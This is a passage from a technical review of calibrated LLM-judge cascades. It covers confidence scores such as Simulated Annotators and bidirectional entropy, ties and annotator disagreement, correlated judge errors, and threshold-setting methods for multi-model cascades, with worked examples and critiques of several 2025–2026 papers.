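Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, ran the method with newer open judges, up to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They also used 500 calibration examples, a δ of 10% and 1,000 random splits. With the original confidence score, the share of runs that met the target of 85% agreement ranged from 37% to 91% across four datasets and two cascades. They attribute the failures to confidence scores that don't rise steadily with agreement, and propose training a better score.

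A better confidence score can raise coverage, but a bad one can't explain these failures. Fixed-sequence testing is valid in any order fixed in advance, so a poor ranking should make the cascade abstain more, not miss its target. Some of the low figures could come from counting runs with no accepted pairs as failures, but that can't explain one result on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. One cascade, which used the probability of the verdict as its confidence score, missed the target in all 1,000 runs. It accepted 58.6% of pairs on average, so at least 586 of those runs must have accepted some pairs. A correct test on random splits would miss in about 10% of runs at most, apart from chance variation in the test pairs. Either the calibration pairs differed from the test pairs in some way, or the code didn't carry out the test as described.

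Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, make a similar argument about choosing the best of 5 to 20 answers. With ten answers, cascades calibrated in the original way met a target of 81% agreement in only 64% to 68% of runs. Their alternative first narrows the answers to a shortlist that usually contains the one people prefer, then accepts the judge's choice from it only if the judge is confident. This method met the target in 91% to 94% of runs.

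But the judge's choice either matches the human one or doesn't, however many answers there are, so the original test remains valid. More answers make the task harder and should reduce coverage. The paper's figures for the original method also conflict. For one small judge on TL;DR, agreement averaged 77% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, yet 53.8% of runs reportedly reached 81%. With that average and spread, at most about a third could have done so. Unlike the original, the shortlist method must assume that the preferred answer is missing from the shortlist no more often in accepted cases than in others.

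### When people disagree

Jung and colleagues checked whether the cascade abstains on pairs that people also find hard. They collected three to five new judgments for each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs and measured the share of annotators who chose the majority answer. At a target of 90% agreement, that share averaged 0.902 on the pairs the cascade judged and 0.815 on those it didn't. Annotators flipping coins would average between 0.69 and 0.75, because in a group this small one side usually wins by chance. The judged and unjudged pairs didn't differ significantly in how much the two answers overlapped or in their relative lengths, so the abstentions seem to reflect disagreement among people.

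Matching the majority is easier than matching individuals. Suppose a judge matches the majority on 90% of pairs and each person matches it on 90.2%. If the judge's errors are spread evenly over clear and disputed pairs, it agrees with a randomly chosen person only about 82% of the time. Even a judge that always matched the majority would agree with a randomly chosen person only 90.2% of the time.

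The difference affects how to read the results, because the datasets have different kinds of labels. TL;DR has several annotators per pair, so its label is a majority vote. Chatbot Arena and Auto-J have one human label per pair, so the guarantee there covers agreement with the one person who provided it. The 90% target on TL;DR and the 85% target on Chatbot Arena therefore refer to different kinds of agreement, and the second may be more demanding. If a single label differs from the majority 10% of the time at random, 85% agreement with single labels corresponds to about 94% agreement with the majority. A company with only one label per case can treat its guarantee as a cautious estimate of majority agreement, or pay for more annotators and reach a majority target with higher coverage.

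Raw agreement also depends on how easy it is to agree by luck. When each of two answers wins half the time, a judge that guesses will match the label in 50% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For a balanced choice between two answers, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6 and 90% gives 0.8. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which covers judges that grade answers for accuracy, found an average kappa of 0.80 between people and compared models against it. People's agreement varies by task, so a company should measure how often its own staff agree before setting a target.

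### Ties

A tie leaves no preferred answer for a model judge to agree with. Jung and colleagues left ties out when they compared confidence scores, but Auto-J includes "tie" as a third label. GPT-4 agreed with people on only 63.2% of the Auto-J pairs, and Jung and colleagues suggest the extra label may be the reason. The cascade still reached 80% agreement, its highest target on Auto-J, by judging 42.6% of the pairs.

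Removing ties from the calibration set changes what the guarantee means. Suppose a cascade accepts 100 pairs, of which people consider 10 to be ties, and it picks the wrong answer in 5 of the other 90. Without the ties, the error rate is 5.6%. In use, the cascade has no human labels to identify ties, so it also picks a winner in those 10. If those verdicts count as errors, the rate is 15%. Leaving ties out is reasonable if either answer would do, as when a system only has to choose which of two drafts to send, but it is wrong if the verdicts will be used as evidence that one system is better than another.

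Ties can also come from the vote itself, because four annotators may split two against two. Li and colleagues assume there is always a single preferred answer, so the user has to choose a rule for split votes before calibration, such as asking a fifth person or treating the pair as a tie, and apply it to every case.

### Evaluations that leave out the hard cases

In the support company's pipeline, a person handles each case on which the cascade abstains, but in an evaluation often nobody does. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), for example, presents a judge that searches the web when it is unsure and flags a case for human review if the search doesn't help. According to a footnote, the study had no human review and excluded the flagged cases.

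Excluding the pairs of answers that the cascade leaves unjudged can change the result even if every accepted verdict is right. Suppose an evaluation compares two chatbots, A and B, on 1,000 questions. The cascade judges 600 pairs of answers and correctly finds that people prefer A in 420 of them, a win rate of 70%. People prefer A in only 160 of the other 400 pairs, so A's true win rate is 580 in 1,000, or 58%. Someone who sees only the accepted verdicts can conclude only that the true rate is between 42% and 82%, depending on which chatbot people prefer in the unjudged pairs.

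The problem is worst when the systems are similar, because their answers are often close in quality. The cascade is then likely to abstain more and leave out many of the pairs that would help decide between them. Coverage can also differ between comparisons. If the cascade judges 80% of the pairs for one competitor and 40% for another, the two win rates come from different mixes of easy and hard questions.

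Errors among the judged pairs can also favour one system. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, warn that judges' biases, such as a preference for their own outputs, can distort comparisons between models. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, say that model judgments often differ systematically from human ones. The guarantee limits the distortion because each wrong verdict moves only one win from one system to the other. With a 10% error rate, the measured win rate on judged pairs is off by at most 10 points. A measured win rate of 70% for A would still show that A is ahead on those pairs, but 55% would not.

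The evaluator can correct for missing pairs by having people judge a random sample of them. If people judge 100 of the 400 unjudged pairs and prefer A in 40, the estimate for the whole set is

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%

with a margin of about four points either way from sampling the unjudged pairs. Since people disagree more on such pairs, it makes sense to ask several annotators about each one. A random sample of the judged pairs, also labelled by people, would show whether the cascade's errors favour one of the systems.

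## Which confidence signals let a judge accept more verdicts?

A threshold test works with any confidence score, but coverage depends on how well the score ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. Researchers have tried several ways to get a good ranking from a model judge. They have also tried giving an unsure judge more evidence before it escalates.

### Equal accuracy, different coverage

Suppose two judges each compare 500 pairs of answers and get 100 wrong, so both are 80% accurate. The table sorts each judge's verdicts by confidence, in groups of 100.

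| Verdicts | Errors by judge A | Errors by judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 100 | 2 | 18 |
| Next 100 | 5 | 19 |
| Next 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Next 100 | 33 | 21 |
| Least confident 100 | 50 | 22 |

With a 10% target and δ at 10%, judge A passes the exact test on its top 100, 200 and 300 verdicts, with 2, 7 and 17 errors. It fails on its top 400, with 50 errors, so its coverage is 60%. Judge B has an error rate of 18% even among its most confident verdicts, so it fails at every threshold and has no coverage.

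The usual measure of ranking is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. If the order within each group of 100 is random, judge A scores 0.81 and judge B about 0.53. A higher AUROC usually means higher coverage but doesn't guarantee it, because AUROC measures the whole ranking, while coverage at a strict target depends on the most confident verdicts.

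*Expected calibration error* measures how far confidence differs from accuracy. It groups verdicts by confidence, often into ten bins, and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. A judge that is right 80% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.8 has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it can't meet a 10% error target. An equally accurate judge that reports 0.99 when it is right and 0.98 when it is wrong has a calibration error of about 0.19, but it is far better for setting a threshold because it ranks every correct verdict above every wrong one.

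### Asking the judge once

The simplest score is the *label probability*. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Where the verdict begins, the user reads the probabilities of "A" and "B", rescales them to add up to 1, and takes the larger as the confidence. *Stated confidence* comes from a prompt that asks the model for a number between 0 (a guess) and 1 (certainty), so it also works when the user can't see the model's probabilities.

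Jung and colleagues tested both scores on AlpacaEval, a set of paired chatbot answers, and on the TL;DR summaries. GPT-4-turbo was much too confident by both scores, and its stated confidence was little better than chance at ranking its verdicts, with an AUROC of 0.55 on each dataset.

Stated confidence can look well calibrated yet fail to separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers to chat questions. The model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.096, about half that of its label probability (0.185), but its AUROC was only 0.48, compared with 0.74 for label probability. Across four models and three benchmarks, the AUROC of stated confidence never rose above about 0.50. One would expect this pattern from a model that states nearly the same confidence for every verdict.

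Newer models do much better. *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a September 2026 comparison of seventeen judges, asked GPT-6 to state a probability for each label. The AUROC was 0.89 on RewardBench (pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning), 0.91 on JudgeBench (pairs in which one answer is objectively correct) and 0.83 on HaluEval (answers to check against supplied evidence). Results from older models are therefore not a good reason to rule out stated confidence.

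### Simulated Annotators

Jung and colleagues' own score, Simulated Annotators, replaces one prompt with several. Each prompt contains a few examples of one person's choices, so that the model imitates that person. In the main tests, there were five simulated annotators with five examples each. The score averages their label probabilities:

c = max over labels y of (1/N) × Σ p(y | case, examples from annotator j)

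The sum runs over all N annotators. Suppose the five prompts give answer A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40. The average is 0.75, so the verdict is A with confidence 0.75. Disagreement among the simulated annotators lowers the confidence, as it would with real ones. The examples, like everything else in the prompt, must come from outside the calibration set.

The table gives the results for GPT-4-turbo, including two variants that test whether imitating individuals matters. One labels the examples with the majority's choice. The other, a control, keeps the example questions and answers but picks the preferred answer by coin flip.

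| Confidence score | AlpacaEval: calibration error / AUROC | TL;DR: calibration error / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 0.217 / 0.642 | 0.196 / 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 / 0.550 | 0.194 / 0.548 |
| Five prompts, random labels | 0.113 / 0.705 | 0.079 / 0.734 |
| Five prompts, majority labels | 0.106 / 0.718 | 0.062 / 0.755 |
| Five prompts, individual labels | 0.095 / 0.723 | 0.039 / 0.755 |

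Compared with label probability, random labels reduced calibration error 85% as much as the full method did on AlpacaEval and 75% as much on TL;DR. Most of the improvement therefore comes from averaging several prompts that contain examples, rather than from imitating people. Real labels helped more with ranking on TL;DR, where random labels hardly improved AUROC, but even the full method gained only 0.024. Majority labels worked almost as well as individual ones, which helps users who have only one label per case.

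Simulated Annotators made a bigger difference for a weak judge. On AlpacaEval, Mistral-7B's label probability ranked its verdicts slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.46. Using Simulated Annotators raised the AUROC to 0.63.

### Asking in both orders

Model judges often favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Bidirectional Preference Entropy, the score that Badshah and colleagues presented at ICML 2026 as part of SCOPE, asks about each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Call one of the answers X. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge prefers X when X comes first, and p₂ the probability that it prefers X when X comes second. The score averages them and takes the entropy of the result, a measure of uncertainty:

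p̄ = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

s = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

The verdict is X if p̄ is above 0.5, and the pipeline accepts it if s is low enough. Suppose the judge gives X a probability of 0.95 when it comes first but only 0.55 when it comes second. Then p̄ is 0.75, and

s = 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386 = 0.56

If both probabilities were 0.95, s would be 0.20. A judge that always gives 0.95 to whichever answer comes first has a p̄ of 0.5 and the highest possible entropy, 0.69. A single call that showed X first would have given a confidence of 0.95 in all three cases.

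Any improvement comes from averaging the probabilities across the two orders, not from the entropy formula. Entropy falls steadily as p̄ moves away from 0.5, so the larger of p̄ and 1 − p̄ would rank the verdicts the same way.

Badshah and colleagues tested four open models on 2,000 pairs from each of MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties. They split each set in half 1,000 times, calibrated on one half and tested on the other. The new score had a higher AUROC than label probability in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.001 to 0.073. It also beat a simpler score that records only whether the judge's verdicts agree when it sees the pair in both orders. The simpler score has just two levels, so it offers little choice of threshold.

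SCOPE sets its threshold with LEC's rule. The theorem behind that rule is wrong as stated, but the average error in these tests stayed within the 10% target, at 9.7% to 9.9%. The table compares SCOPE's coverage with that of the obvious method, which used label probability.

| Judge | MT-Bench: SCOPE / obvious | RewardBench: SCOPE / obvious | Chatbot Arena: SCOPE / obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% / 10.2% | 59.4% / 43.0% | 43.0% / 29.7% |
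| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% / 56.6% | 89.2% / 82.7% | 46.6% / 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% / 42.6% | 98.3% / 95.7% | 55.1% / 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% / 39.6% | 93.5% / 87.2% | 58.3% / 56.5% |

The largest gain the paper reports, 2.4 times as many accepted verdicts, comes from Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench. The threshold rule can't explain this gain, because with the same score, the obvious method's looser condition would accept at least as many verdicts. Averaging the two orders produced a better ranking and slightly more accurate verdicts. SCOPE accepted fewer verdicts in two of the combinations, but in those the obvious method's average error was above the target, at 12.4% and 11.4%.

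Badshah and colleagues also compared their score with Simulated Annotators, using the two smaller Qwen models. Their score had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.81 with two calls per pair, compared with 0.59 to 0.69 for Simulated Annotators with five. But their version of Simulated Annotators measured confidence as the share of the five annotators who voted for the winning answer, which can only be 60%, 80% or 100%. The original method, by Jung and colleagues, averages probabilities, which gives a much finer ranking, so it might have done better.

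### Agreement between repeated answers

A judge's verdict is one of a few labels, but many pipelines need confidence in a longer output. Kotte compared six scores on the eight datasets described earlier. The best general score was *self-consistency*, the share of ten sampled answers that match the model's main answer, which had the highest AUROC on seven of the eight datasets, from 0.60 to 0.82. On those seven, two scores based on the probabilities of individual words had AUROCs from about 0.49 to 0.62.

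Data extraction was the exception, where one of the word-level scores, the margin between the most likely candidates, reached 0.82, against 0.73 for self-consistency. Semantic entropy, another sampling score, is meant to group answers by meaning before measuring how varied they are. It was close to chance on the other seven datasets, but Kotte grouped answers by exact wording, so this was a weak test of the idea. The remaining two scores each applied to only one type of task.

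Combining the scores helped little. A combination fitted on separate labels raised AUROC by an average of 0.004 and never certified a configuration that all the individual scores had failed to certify. Companies should still use separate labels to fit or choose a score, because trying six scores on the calibration set and keeping the one with the highest coverage favors scores that did well by chance, just as trying six times as many thresholds would.

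### JEV as a first judge

JEV is a commercial model that returns a probability for each allowed label and writes no text. According to *JEV-as-a-Judge*, it costs about 4 cents per thousand judgments, compared with $12 for GPT-6, and its median response time is 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 seconds for GPT-6.

The paper defines JEV's confidence as its highest label probability, averaging both orders for pairs. JEV's confidence was at least 0.9 on 3,744 of 4,850 benchmark items. On these, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%. On the remaining 1,106 items, JEV was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 75.0%. GPT-6 was therefore more accurate only on the items that a threshold of 0.9 would escalate.

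JEV does well when the judge can find the verdict directly in the text, such as when checking an answer against supplied evidence, but falls behind when the judge must reason to reach it. On logic puzzles, JEV was right 68% of the time, compared with 96% for GPT-6.

A cascade from JEV to GPT-6, with its threshold fixed in advance at 0.9, escalated 31% of 1,610 new pairs. It was right on 93.4% of the pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone. On the JudgeBench pairs, which are harder for JEV, the cascade escalated 65% and was 0.7 percentage points less accurate than GPT-6.

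How a judge's confidence ranks its verdicts matters as well as its accuracy. On JudgeBench, the open model Qwen3.5-27B was almost as accurate as JEV (77.4% against 78.6%), but with thresholds chosen by the same rule, it accepted 20% of the test pairs while JEV accepted 35%.

Asking in both orders and averaging the results helps some current judges much more than others. It raised the AUROC of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.82 to 0.91, because more than half of the verdicts that changed with the order had a confidence of at least 0.9. For JEV, only 3 of the 95 verdicts that changed had a confidence that high, and its AUROC stayed almost the same.

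The paper's thresholds limit the accuracy lost relative to GPT-6, not the error rate among accepted verdicts. In simulations, choosing the lowest threshold with an observed loss of at most two points led to a true loss of more than two points in 40% to 50% of draws. Using a lower confidence bound on the difference in accuracy cut this to about 5% with roughly 100 labels. In a live test of the bound on 570 pairs from two new workloads, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%. JEV alone was only 76.1% accurate, so the cascade escalated 74% of pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

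That bound relies on a bell-curve approximation, which an exact test would avoid. If the cascade and GPT-6 are right on the same labelled cases, the estimated spread is zero and the threshold passes no matter how few cases there are.

JEV's confidence is least reliable on misleading inputs. RM-Bench includes pairs in which the wrong answer is more elaborately written than the right one. On these pairs, 7.9% of verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was more elaborate. A threshold of 0.99 restored GPT-6's accuracy but required escalating 76% of the pairs.

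JEV agreed with human labels only 53.5% of the time on open-ended responses with no reference text, although its average confidence was 0.91. Its AUROC was 0.50, so no threshold would have helped. GPT-5.4, the stronger judge tested there, agreed with people only 56% of the time, so escalating to it would have achieved little.

### Errors that judges share

Escalation corrects an error only if the next judge gets the case right. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested how often this happens when judges rate outputs against written criteria. They had JEV and three low-priced language models make the same 5,003 ratings, drawn from seven benchmarks with human labels, then examined 84 of JEV's most confident errors.

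The three models gave 252 verdicts on those cases, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have repeated it, judging by how often each model gave the same wrong answer on similar cases. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the wrong answer 94.8% of the time.

Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated cascades that start with JEV, and the main benefit of escalating was lower cost rather than higher accuracy. A cascade can be more accurate than its second judge only if it keeps cases that the first judge gets right and the second would get wrong, and there were few of these. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, no cascade with a low-priced second judge beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. In the main comparison, a cascade could match the best language model for less than half its cost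 on seven of nine sets of ratings.

On JudgeBench, by contrast, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A stronger model can solve a logic puzzle that a weaker one can't, but it can't work out an unwritten convention that human raters followed. The JudgeBench figure also covers all of JEV's errors, not only the confident ones. When JEV's confidence was 1, JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of 2,332 items.

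Some shared errors come from problems with the labels. Among cases rated by several people, the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors. In a human check of HaluEval answers, the evidence did not support the label in 24 of the 26 cases where both JEV and GPT-6 were marked wrong. A company that finds many shared errors should therefore check its labels before paying for a stronger judge.

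Agreement among judges is also a weaker confidence signal when the judges make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula used earlier for related cases, nine such judges count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If they all chose the same wrong label on each of those 51 items, accepting only unanimous verdicts would give an error rate of 51/341, or 15%.

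The problem can be worse when a judge checks answers from a similar model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it too. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family. The support company could reduce this risk by choosing a judge from a different family than the model that drafts its replies, but their errors would still be correlated.

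### Searching before escalating

When a judge lacks a fact, giving it evidence may help more than escalating to a stronger judge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (August 2026) tests a judge that decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If the entropy of the verdict is too high, the system adds the top three web search results to the prompt and asks the judge again, with a separate threshold for the second verdict.

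In tests on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, search greatly increased coverage. With a 20% target and Qwen3-8B both answering the questions and judging the answers, coverage rose from 7% to 82% on questions people had typed into Google. Search also made the verdicts more accurate. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, accuracy before applying any thresholds rose from 58% to 76%.

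The controls show the search results did not cause all of the extra coverage. The table gives coverage for the same judge at a 20% target.

| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 59% | 5% |
| Judge asked to check its own verdict | 60% | 7% |
| Search prompt with no results in it | 83% | 57% |
| Search prompt with results | 100% | 74% |

On HotpotQA, the second prompt alone, with no evidence supplied, accounted for 52 of the 69 percentage points gained. The paper's statement that the controls without search reached at most 7% does not account for this result. A company should therefore try rewording its prompt before paying for searches.

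Fine-tuning the judge to predict its own errors also raised coverage from 4% to 44% on HotpotQA at a 10% target. But on TriviaQA at a 5% target, it cut coverage from 12% to zero. The fine-tuning used calibration labels, and each case was scored by a model trained on the other cases. A strict guarantee would need separate labels for training.

The coverage figures also depend on not correcting for the threshold search during calibration. The procedure searches every pair of thresholds, as many as a million with 1,000 calibration cases, and applies the exact bound to each as is. Average error over 100 splits stayed within the target in every test, but the average doesn't show how many splits exceeded it, and δ limits how often that happens. With a Bonferroni correction, coverage at the 20% target fell from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on the Google questions. Fixed-sequence testing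 of a short list of threshold pairs, chosen on separate labels, would probably lose less coverage.

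## How are thresholds set when several models answer in turn?

In a cascade, the first model's threshold determines which queries the second model receives, so two thresholds that each meet the target alone can miss it when used together. Researchers have tried to fix this by searching for both thresholds at once, accepting an answer only when calibration rules out every alternative, or giving each model a share of the permitted errors.

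### Two good thresholds that fail together

Suppose the support company uses a small model to answer customers' questions, with a large model as backup, and wants at most 5% of accepted answers to be wrong. It labels both models' answers to 1,000 queries and uses all 1,000 to set each model's threshold. This example ignores sampling error to keep the arithmetic simple. The small model's threshold accepts 600 answers, 30 of them wrong, and the large model's accepts 800, 40 of them wrong, so both error rates are exactly 5%.

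In use, the large model receives only the 400 queries that the small model escalates. The table divides its answers accordingly.

| Queries | Accepted by the large model | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 800 | 40 | 5.0% |
| The 600 that the small model accepts | 560 | 8 | 1.4% |
| The 400 that the small model escalates | 240 | 32 | 13.3% |

The large model's 5% error rate depended on easy queries that the small model now answers. The cascade accepts 840 answers, of which 30 + 32 = 62 are wrong, an error rate of 7.4%.

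Calibrating the large model only on the escalated queries avoids this mistake, as Jung and colleagues do with judges. But it requires each model to meet the target separately, which can reduce coverage.

### Searching for both thresholds at once

Wang and colleagues extend LEC to two models by treating the cascade as a single system. For each pair of thresholds, they run the cascade on the calibration cases and apply LEC's rule to all the answers it accepts, so the sum of (error − α) must again be −1 or less. They then choose the passing pair that accepts the most answers.

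In the example, the separately chosen thresholds give 62 − 0.05 × 840 = 20, so that pair fails. Suppose that with stricter thresholds the small model accepts 500 answers with 15 wrong, and the large model accepts 250 of the rest with 21 wrong. The sum is then 36 − 0.05 × 750 = −1.5, and the pair passes. The large model has an error rate of 8.4% on the answers it accepts, but the small model's 3% brings the combined rate below 5%. Calibrating the models in sequence would rule out this pair.

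Wang and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, using half for calibration and averaging over 500 random splits. At a 5% target, the small model Qwen2.5-3B alone accepted 20.3% of the test questions. With Llama-3.1-8B behind it, the cascade accepted 33.9%, with Qwen answering 17.4% of the test questions and Llama 16.5%. Qwen accepted fewer questions in the cascade because the joint search gave it a stricter threshold. When Wang and colleagues calibrated each model separately with the same rule, the cascade missed its target.

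Most of the extra coverage came from Llama, which accepted 33.4% of the questions alone. Putting Qwen in front of it added half a percentage point, and about 17% of the queries never reached Llama. In a second cascade, Qwen2.5-7B came first and Llama second. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 50.7% alone, and the cascade accepted 51.0%. Across six targets from 5% to 30%, both cascades accepted at most about 4% more correct answers than the better of their two models did alone. All three are small models from 2024, so a cascade that ends with a much stronger model might gain more.

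The theorem for two models relies on the same step that makes LEC's single-model theorem fail. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the LEC paper, confirms the single-model failure by exact calculation. In its example, with 25 calibration cases and a 20% target, LEC's rule has an error rate of 20.8% among accepted answers.

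*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a valid way to search for two thresholds jointly. It studies a cascade in which a model first answers from memory and, if unsure, answers again using retrieved documents. At each pair of thresholds, the method applies the exact binomial test to all the answers the cascade accepts. The pairs form a grid, and all of δ starts at one pair, which is chosen using 40% of the calibration cases. The tests use the other 60%. When a pair passes, its share of δ moves to neighbouring pairs in which one threshold is slightly more permissive.

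This method extends fixed-sequence testing from a line of candidate thresholds to a grid. Unlike the uncorrected search in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, it gives a high-probability guarantee on the error rate among the answers the cascade accepts.

On TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions, with Llama-3.2-3B and an 11% target, the joint method accepted 1,643 correct answers, compared with 1,390 for always searching and 1,028 for calibrating the two stages in sequence. Sequential calibration probably did worse than always searching because the first stage answered the easy questions, so the second had to meet the target on the hard ones alone.

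In the main results, always searching accepted at least as many correct answers as the joint method on two other datasets for both Llama models, so the cascade's advantage was that it searched less often. The sequential baseline often found no thresholds at the stricter targets on these datasets, but the comparison seems unfair. In Jung and colleagues' procedure, a first stage with no valid threshold escalates everything, so the second stage should have done almost as well as always searching.

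### Accepting when only one answer is left

*Conformal Cascade*, from July 2026, replaces the confidence threshold with a prediction set, the possible answers that conformal prediction returns. The method works for questions with a fixed list of options. Each model answers a question 16 times, and an option stays in the set if its frequency among the 16 reaches a cut-off. Calibration sets this cut-off so that, on average, the set contains the right option with probability at least 1 − α. If exactly one option remains, the cascade accepts it. Otherwise, it passes the question to the next model.

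Suppose 10 of the 16 answers are A, four are B, one is C and one is D. With a cut-off of eight, only A remains and the cascade accepts it. With a cut-off of four, both A and B remain, so the cascade escalates the question.

For K models, the paper proves that

P(accepted and wrong) ≤ K × α

A model's wrong answer can be accepted only if its prediction set omits the correct option, which happens on at most a share α of all queries. Each model therefore adds at most α to the rate of accepted errors per query, and K models add at most Kα. With two models, the user sets α to 5% to limit accepted errors to 10% of queries.

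The method calibrates every model on all the questions. Doing so caused the failure in the opening example, but it does no harm here because the bound concerns errors per query. In that example, the large model's 32 errors on escalated queries were among the 40 it made on the full set, so the cascade could have had at most 30 + 40 = 70 accepted errors in 1,000 queries, however hard the escalated ones were.

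The paper also gives a stronger result, a limit of α on the accepted error rate itself. This result also assumes that, among the questions that a given model is the first to accept, its set still contains the right answer at least 1 − α of the time.

This assumption is doubtful. Suppose a model's sets miss the right answer on 100 of 1,000 questions, as an α of 10% allows. If the sets for 600 questions contain every option, all 100 misses must be among the other 400. If 200 of those 400 sets contain a single option and account for 80 of the misses, 40% of the accepted answers are wrong. Without the assumption, the theorem guarantees only that the error rate among accepted answers is at most Kα divided by coverage.

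Jin and Candès encountered this problem in their drug search, where most of the selected molecules were inactive. Gazin, Heller and colleagues therefore developed procedures that limit the error rate among just the prediction sets a user considers informative, such as small ones (*Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, 2024). Solomon, Roquain and colleagues derived the best such procedure for cases where the probabilities are known, then calibrated it to work with estimated probabilities (*Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, 2026).

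The experiments in *Conformal Cascade* don't test the assumption, because the logs don't show how often each model's single-option sets were wrong. The experiments cover 18 multiple-choice benchmarks and four families of open models, with a small and a larger model from each family. With α at 10%, the cascade's final set missed the right answer more than 12% of the time in seven of the 72 combinations of benchmark and model family. The highest miss rate was 13.8%, well below the 20% that the theorem allows for two models.

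In 22 combinations, the final set always contained the right option, almost certainly because it contained every option. If the right option appears in none of a model's 16 answers on more than 10% of the calibration questions, the cut-off has to fall to zero, which keeps every option in the set on every question. On five benchmarks, the small model accepted no questions in any of the four families. The paper attributes this to answers that are too varied, but a model that is consistently wrong on more than 10% of questions would have the same effect. A confidence threshold could still accept questions on which all 16 answers agree, if those answers are reliable enough.

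A low miss rate is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Llama cascade's sets never missed at an α of 10%, but the cascade answered only 35.3% of the questions correctly even at its best setting.

The paper mainly compares *Conformal Cascade* with simpler rules, such as escalating when too few of the sampled answers agree. *Conformal Cascade* had higher final accuracy in 49 of the 72 combinations, tied in six and did worse in 17, with differences ranging from +4.6 to −4.5 percentage points. For both *Conformal Cascade* and the simpler rules, the paper reports the setting that did best on the test data, so a company that has to choose its setting in advance may see a different result.

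At least one of these differences is hard to explain. On the exam questions of AGI-Eval, the cascade of Phi models escalated every question and scored 45.7%, while the larger Phi model alone scored 51.0% with the same sampled answers. The paper's explanation is that the cascade chose the most frequent answer within the final set instead of the most frequent overall. But a set that keeps the most frequent options always includes the most frequent one, so the two choices can differ only when answers tie. Details of the code may therefore account for some of the wins and losses.

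### Giving each model a share of the errors

Sun and colleagues, in November 2026, also limit accepted errors per query, but they measure each model's contribution within the cascade. Their method, CompCRC, gives each model a share of the target. A cascade stops at the first answer it accepts, so every accepted error comes from exactly one model, and the models' errors per query add up to the cascade's. In the opening example, the small model contributes 30 errors in 1,000 queries (3.0%) and the large one 32 (3.2%), for a total of 6.2%. The two models' accepted error rates, 5% and 13.3%, can't be added because they have different denominators.

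The experiments use three models, with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters, and a different set of labelled cases for each step:

1. On 255 cases, Sun and colleagues build up to eight candidate configurations. Each has its own thresholds and its own way of dividing the target, such as equally or with larger shares for cheaper models.
2. On another 1,000 cases, they choose the candidate with the lowest cost per correct answer.
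3. They freeze that configuration and check each model's share on new cases, using 318 for each of the first two models and 384 for the third.

A model with m accepted errors in n certification cases passes if

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ its share of α

The user deploys the cascade only if every model passes. This is the conformal risk control rule, applied to a threshold that is already fixed. By a similar counting argument, the chance that a model passes and then has an accepted error on a new case is at most its share. The certification cases are not used to choose the thresholds, so the proof avoids the problem in LEC's proof.

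The guarantee applies to an average in which a failed check counts as zero errors. Suppose a model's true contribution is 11% and its share is 10%. With 318 cases, the model passes the check about one time in five, and the company then deploys it even though it exceeds its share. This still satisfies the theorem because the check fails the rest of the time, which brings the average down to about 2%. An exact binomial test of the frozen configuration could instead give a high-probability guarantee, and it could apply directly to the accepted error rate.

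The three models also don't need separate certification sets. They could all use the same 1,020 cases, because the proof covers each model's check separately and holds even when the checks are correlated.

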